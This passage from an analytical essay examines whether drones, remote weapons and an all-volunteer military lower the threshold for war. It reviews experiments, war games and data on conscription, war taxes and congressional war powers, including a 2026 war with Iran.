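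Readers preferred drones to ground troops for every purpose, and to crewed aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. The differences were small. The gap in support between using drones and using ground troops was about as large as the gap in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip public opinion if the country were almost evenly divided, but would not make an unpopular war popular.

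For their 2018 book, Walsh and Schulzke ran a simpler version of the experiment, about an attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen, with 1,000 people who represented the adult population and another 1,202 recruited online. In the representative group, people who read about an attack by ground troops had 28 percent lower odds of giving it the fullest support than people who read about a drone attack. If half of those who read about drones had given that much support, about 42 percent of those who read about ground troops would have. Walsh and Schulzke found no reliable difference between drones and crewed aircraft. Americans seem to care about keeping soldiers off the ground, which air forces could do long before they had drones.

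Another of their experiments tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. When readers considered a risky attack but a nonviolent option was also available, they wanted to try the nonviolent option first, whichever weapon the attack involved.

Even the slightly higher support for using drones rather than ground troops may come from what readers assume about the conflict. Readers who learn that a president has chosen drones may suppose that sending soldiers would have been unusually dangerous. In three further experiments in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) led readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the drone and ground attacks then did not differ. This result is more convincing because Walsh was correcting his own earlier work.

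So Americans do not seem eager to back a war just because machines can fight it. These findings are weaker evidence against Latiff than they might appear, because everyone in the experiments had just read a news story about the attack, while he worries about people who never read one. The experiments also measure support before any fighting. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq all began fairly popular and lost support later, and a war without American deaths might stay popular for longer. A president may even gain from a strike. *Presidential use of diversionary drone force and public support* (Boddery and Klein, 2021), which surveyed 1,198 Americans, found that a successful drone strike raised the president's approval.

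Autonomous weapons should add little where remotely piloted drones already work because, as Walsh and Schulzke point out, the pilots are already safe, far from the battlefield. But today's drones are slow and easy to shoot down, so they work best against militants without air defenses, who pose little danger to crewed aircraft either. Autonomous weapons could matter more if they worked against a country that can jam radio links, as Latiff and McCloskey expected in 2013, or if they replaced infantry. They would then spare troops on missions that still put many at risk.

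### Starting a fight and escalating one

Presidents can order strikes without asking voters, so their own attitudes may matter more. In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) studied George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They estimated each man's attitude to risk from the verbs he used. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they report that Obama avoided risk and relied heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to send crewed aircraft. Drone strikes rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

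Obama's drone campaign is probably the best available answer to Lucas's challenge. Most American drone strikes on militants in this period hit Pakistan's tribal areas, and a cautious president is unlikely to have sent soldiers there hundreds of times. But Obama also had many more armed drones than Bush did, and two presidents are a very small sample. Macdonald and Schneider studied which weapon a president chooses, so their research cannot show whether Obama would have used a different weapon or done nothing without drones.

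Lucas might also deny that a series of strikes is a war. He writes about wars, while Latiff often writes more broadly about the use of force. The threshold for using force is how strong a leader's reasons must be. Drones may well lower it for firing a missile, but that doesn't mean they lower it for an invasion.

A single strike can still lead to a war if each side keeps hitting back harder. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether drones make this more likely. He divided 28 people with military experience among seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three had lost a plane and its crew of four.

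All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed responses such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. Seven games is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, assigning the teams at random would have produced this exact split only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favored a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

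Real crises have gone the same way. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg has since told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force, but he argues that they also make leaders less likely to escalate. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) adds that drones can provide intelligence that averts a serious conflict, and that a drone attack is less of an affront to the target country's honor. In another war game, however, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected little retaliation, so countries may have more clashes even if each is less dangerous.

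Latiff expects the prospect of American deaths to make leaders cautious. It may do so before a war, but once a crisis has begun, actual deaths can make leaders want to retaliate. Removing people from the battlefield could therefore lead to more small attacks but fewer large wars.

Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk, though, and when a player on one team wondered whether to escalate, a colleague immediately objected. An automated system that answers an attack within seconds would leave no time for anyone to object.

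## Would a draft make the public pay attention and restrain leaders?

Latiff's boldest remedy is a draft, which would bring back the personal risk that volunteers and machines have taken away from most families. He writes in *Future Peace* that if the country is going to keep fighting endless wars, the simplest solution might be "some form of conscripted service". In *Existenz*, he goes further and says everyone should have to serve, with "no exceptions". He wants a draft because it would force people to think about war, and says that sharing the burden fairly isn't the point.

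Latiff concedes that Americans are very unlikely to accept conscription unless someone attacks the United States directly, and asks for a public discussion in the meantime. Even an attack may not be enough, since the September 11 attacks did not bring back the draft. Fewer than 20 percent of Americans want one, according to GZERO Media's *Does America need a draft?* The public would also already be paying attention after an attack, so that is when a draft would be least needed to make them do so.

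A draft with "no exceptions" also has a practical problem, because the armed forces could not use everyone. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, roughly three times the number now on active duty. Most would probably do civilian work such as teaching or conservation, and their parents would have little reason to fear a war. A lottery for the military places would keep every family worried until the draw, but most could relax afterward.

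Latiff's other proposals would require less from the public. He would replace the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, tighten oversight of deployments, rely less on contractors and improve education. Mills points out in The Strategy Bridge that Latiff doesn't say which current operations a new authorization should permit. To decide that, members of Congress would have to vote for or against particular wars.

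### A vote on war

Jenkins agrees that universal conscription is politically infeasible and suggests a compromise. Everyone of military age would vote on whether to go to war, and the country would fight only if a majority of voters said yes. Only those who voted yes could be drafted for that war.

The first half has a precedent in a constitutional amendment that Representative Louis Ludlow proposed repeatedly between 1935 and 1940. It would have required a national vote before the country went to war, except when an enemy had attacked the United States or its territories. It came closest to passing in January 1938, when the House voted 209 to 188 against taking it up. The second half appears in Robert Heinlein's science fiction.

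Jenkins himself raises the main objection, which is that a person can reasonably think a war is just and still not want to fight in it, but under his scheme voting no is a way to dodge the draft. He answers that it isn't obviously unjust to ask those who support a burdensome policy to bear its burdens first.

His answer deals with fairness, but the scheme also gives people a reason to vote against wars they support. With tens of millions of people voting, one ballot almost never decides the result, while a yes vote always exposes the voter to the draft. Someone who wants the war is therefore safest voting no and hoping that others vote yes. If enough people reason this way, the country could reject a war that most voters favor. Jenkins expects voters to approve a clearly just war anyway, but this is doubtful when each supporter can leave the fighting to somebody else. The government would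 also have to record how each person voted, which would end the secret ballot.

Latiff replied that the scheme seems no more workable than a simple draft and no fairer than conscripting everyone, and that it would excuse those who voted no. This fits his aim of having opponents and people with no opinion feel the risk too.

### The case for professionals

Mills finds it disappointing that Latiff argues against the volunteer force while warning that war is growing more complex. A soldier who leaves after a year or two has little time to master complicated equipment, and Mills credits volunteers with helping to build the corps of experienced sergeants the American military relies on. Mills is less convincing when he lists China, Russia, Germany and Norway as countries that have ended conscription or begun to move away from it. Russia still drafts young men, Norway extended its draft to women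 in 2015, and Sweden brought conscription back in 2017 after seven years without it.

Peter Feaver, a scholar of civil-military relations at Duke University, defends the volunteer force more broadly. In *Afterword*, Feaver (2026) calls it more effective, ethical, politically sustainable and legitimate than the realistic alternatives. He thinks conscription does better only at spreading civic virtues among citizens. But he says the volunteer force exists chiefly to protect the country and its interests abroad, and that policymakers shouldn't expect it to achieve many other worthy goals.

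Latiff could accept most of this. If the missing civic virtue is the habit of questioning wars, and the country fights unnecessary wars without it, then the volunteer force fails Feaver's own test of protecting the country's interests. Whether a draft would help is a question of fact. Liebert and Golby, in *National Service and the All-Volunteer Force*, expect it would improve neither foreign policy nor national character.

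### What a draft does to opinion

A draft might lower support for a war by making people fear for themselves and their families, or raise it by showing that the government considers the war important. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, tested this with a survey experiment on Americans. They found that conscription reduced support for war in several different settings, and they attributed the effect to self-interest.

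Men who faced the real draft reacted in much the same way. In 1969 the government began drafting men for Vietnam by a lottery of birth dates. The National Interest's *Public Cares More about Policies that Impose Costs or Confer Benefits* (2011) describes research by the political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, who found that men with low numbers, who were likely to be called, became more opposed to the war and voted more Democratic than men with high numbers. Interviews from the 1990s still showed traces of the difference. This is good evidence for Latiff because the danger was real and the two groups differed only by luck.

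However, making the draft fairer may weaken this effect. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked people about defending South Korea. The prospect of a draft lowered support among Democrats, but by less if the draft would make sacrifice more equal. Republicans in that experiment responded to neither the draft nor its fairness. Latiff may not care about fairness, but his draft would have no exceptions, which makes it about as equal as a draft can be. Some people who would oppose a war under an unequal draft might therefore accept one under his.

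Members of Congress have also responded to personal risk. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) studied roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, comparing legislators with draft-age sons to legislators with daughters of the same age. Those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which won 58 percent support on average. Legislators were about 13 points more likely to vote for the draft a year after their youngest son passed the age limit than a year before.

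This is evidence that politicians treat war differently when their own families might have to fight. But the same legislators were no less likely to side with the hawks on votes unrelated to the draft. Latiff wants leaders with something to lose to avoid wars, but these legislators mostly tried to keep their sons out of the army and otherwise supported war as readily as their colleagues.

### Do countries with a draft fight less?

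If conscription restrains leaders, countries that use it should start fewer conflicts. In *No Professional Soldiers, No Militarized Interstate Disputes?*, Choi and James (2003) used data from 1886 to 1992 to test the philosopher Immanuel Kant's claim that standing armies cause wars. They found instead that conscript armies were associated with more disputes.

A later paper by the same two political scientists found that war was less likely between two countries that both had conscription. This is only weak support for Latiff's argument, as Margulies (2024) explains in *Drafting restraint*. If fear of voters held leaders back, they should be more careful with every enemy, including those with volunteer armies. Two countries that both draft soldiers may instead deter each other, because each shows that it could endure a long war.

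Margulies, who teaches at West Point, ran the most complete test, using data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2011. He counted "militarized interstate disputes", in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another, and separately counted those in which a country used force. He also measured the share of each population in the armed forces, because a draft that takes few people may not worry many families.

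| Armed forces | Country-years | Forceful disputes started | Disputes per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with a draft | 616 | 212 | 34 |
| Large, volunteers only | 89 | 14 | 16 |
| Ordinary size, with a draft | 8,047 | 1,078 | 13 |
| Ordinary size, volunteers only | 4,966 | 570 | 11 |

A "country-year" is one country in one year, and a "large" army is one with more than about 2.1 percent of the population. Countries with large conscript armies had by far the highest rate of starting fights. The draft may not be the cause, since countries such as Israel and North Korea have large conscript armies partly because they have dangerous neighbors. When Margulies adjusted for recent wars, the number of neighboring countries, military strength and other differences, conscription had no reliable effect. He also found no sign that it restrained leaders among democracies alone, where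 voters should matter most.

His model gives a 22 percent chance that the United States will start a forceful dispute in a given year with a volunteer military, and a 24.5 percent chance with a draft. The margins of error are more than ten points either way, so the two figures are effectively the same.

Margulies found that a draft did seem to restrain countries with exceptionally large armies. But conscript and volunteer armies began to differ only when about 4 percent of the population was serving, which would be more than 13 million Americans today. Even if Latiff's draft without exceptions put every 18-year-old in uniform for two years alongside the present force, the total would be just under 3 percent.

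These results weaken Latiff's case without refuting it. A growing threat can lead a country both to draft more soldiers and to get into more fights, which could hide some of a draft's restraining effect even after Margulies's adjustments. Margulies also studied how disputes start, whereas Latiff's claim is partly about how long people will put up with a war. Still, anyone who wants to conscript millions of people to prevent wars should be able to point to countries where this has worked.

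### Vietnam

The United States fought in Vietnam with a draft, and about 58,000 Americans died there, compared with roughly 7,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan. By late 1967, more Americans thought sending troops had been a mistake than thought it had not. As Margulies notes, the war went on for five more years, including its two bloodiest. Latiff answers that restraint can take time, which may be true, but most of the 58,000 had died before it came.

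His better answer is that the Vietnam draft was full of exceptions. More than 57 percent of eligible men legally avoided service. Local boards were also less likely to grant deferments to Black men, who had less political influence. Atkinson et al. found that, under this selective system, deaths were 32 percent higher in counties without competitive elections than in counties with them. After the lottery began in late 1969, the government could no longer protect the voters it most needed, and the difference between the counties disappeared. The United States then changed to a strategy in which far fewer Americans died.

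This supports Latiff's insistence on "no exceptions", though Nixon had begun withdrawing troops months before the first lottery, so the lottery can't explain the whole decline in deaths. It also shows that a president under pressure may protect drafted soldiers either by ending a war or by relying more on aircraft and allied troops. With drones and missiles, a president today could protect soldiers much more easily without ending the war, so a draft might push leaders toward the weapons that Latiff thinks make force too tempting.

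Nixon's other response was to end the draft. According to Truthdig's *Was Ending the Draft a Grave Mistake?*, he guessed that young protesters were largely afraid of being called up and hoped that a volunteer force would quiet them. If so, Nixon agreed with Latiff about how a draft affects the public, and ended it for that reason. The draft also did some harm to the bond between the military and civilians that Latiff wants to restore. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, relations between the two reached a low point at the height of the war, partly because of tensions over conscription.

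### Sending people the bill

A war tax would reach people too old to fight and families with no children. In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) ran experiments in which people in the United States and Britain considered a hypothetical war funded by either borrowing or taxes. According to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, more than 5,000 people took part, and taxes reduced support by 11 percent on average and by as much as 16 percent. The effect held across political parties and kinds of conflict.

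Sarah Kreps gave the example in the Niskanen Center's *Episode 15* (2018) of a war whose support might fall from 50 percent to 35 percent if it came with a tax. The effect of a tax didn't depend on party, unlike the effect of a draft in the South Korea experiment. A tax also wouldn't require the military to train millions of people it doesn't need.

But leaders can avoid a war tax, just as they can avoid a draft. Kreps says President Lyndon Johnson delayed a tax for Vietnam because he feared that people who had to pay for the war would turn against it and also scrutinize his social programs. Congress passed an income tax surcharge in 1968, three years after he sent combat troops. Americans now have little patience for the idea. When Kreps and her colleague asked people why they opposed a war tax, some asked whether a tax on walking or breathing would come next.

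### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a war with Iran. Latiff had warned that such a war would have severe consequences around the world, and had predicted that volunteers would fight it while the public stayed home. Volunteers did fight it, but the public did not behave as his argument would suggest.

Americans disliked the Iran war from the beginning. Approval never reached 40 percent, and only about one in three supported the war in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that summer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*. Most Americans were unsure what President Trump wanted to achieve. By comparison, roughly seven in ten had supported the invasion of Iraq in its first weeks.

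They were also paying attention. Navigator Research's *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (2026) found that 77 percent of Americans had heard news of the war, including 66 percent of those who don't actively follow the news. Fifty-four percent opposed military action. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but the Reuters/Ipsos results are consistent with its findings. DeCamp's *Poll* (2026), written for Antiwar.com, reported that after the November elections, 71 percent wanted the incoming Congress to pass a law ending the war, including 51 percent of Republicans.

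So most Americans weren't indifferent. Most didn't support the war the president started, but they had no direct way to stop him until they could vote. The war then helped cost Republicans both houses of Congress, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). As with Iraq, voters punished the party in power after the fighting had started, but this time it took about eight months instead of more than three years.

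Latiff has two reasonable replies. Hearing about a war and telling a pollster that you oppose it take little effort, and people might have protested far more if their sons had been at risk. Many voters may also have cared mainly because gasoline and groceries cost more. That would support his view that people attend to a war when it burdens them, although here the burden came without a draft. Attention can also be easily diverted. *Losing on the Home Front*, which studied the war in Afghanistan, found that soldiers' deaths increased public demand for withdrawal, but much less when a major sporting event crowded them out of the news.

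Even so, a draft seems poorly suited to this war. Air and missile strikes need few conscripts, and remote weapons would keep drafted Americans out of danger just as they do volunteers, so most draftees' families would have had little to fear at the start. If a president will attack with less than 40 percent support, a further drop may not change the decision. Warren, in *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, finds in a mathematical model that a purely conscript army leads to more wars than a volunteer one when leaders need only weak support to start a war.

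If people oppose a war and can't stop it, remedies that give Congress control are more useful. Koh, in an essay that Crawford and Evangelista summarize, blames presidents for using security threats to take over foreign policy, Congress for going along and the courts for deferring. Latiff's new authorization would help only if presidents had to obtain one before they attacked.

In 1973, the year the draft ended, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days, with up to 30 more to get them out safely, unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline. Harold Koh, then the State Department's top lawyer, argued that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced so little danger. His argument supports Latiff's worry about remote weapons better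 than most of Latiff's own examples do. It is also a reason to write a law that applies when American forces attack, whether or not any of them are at risk.
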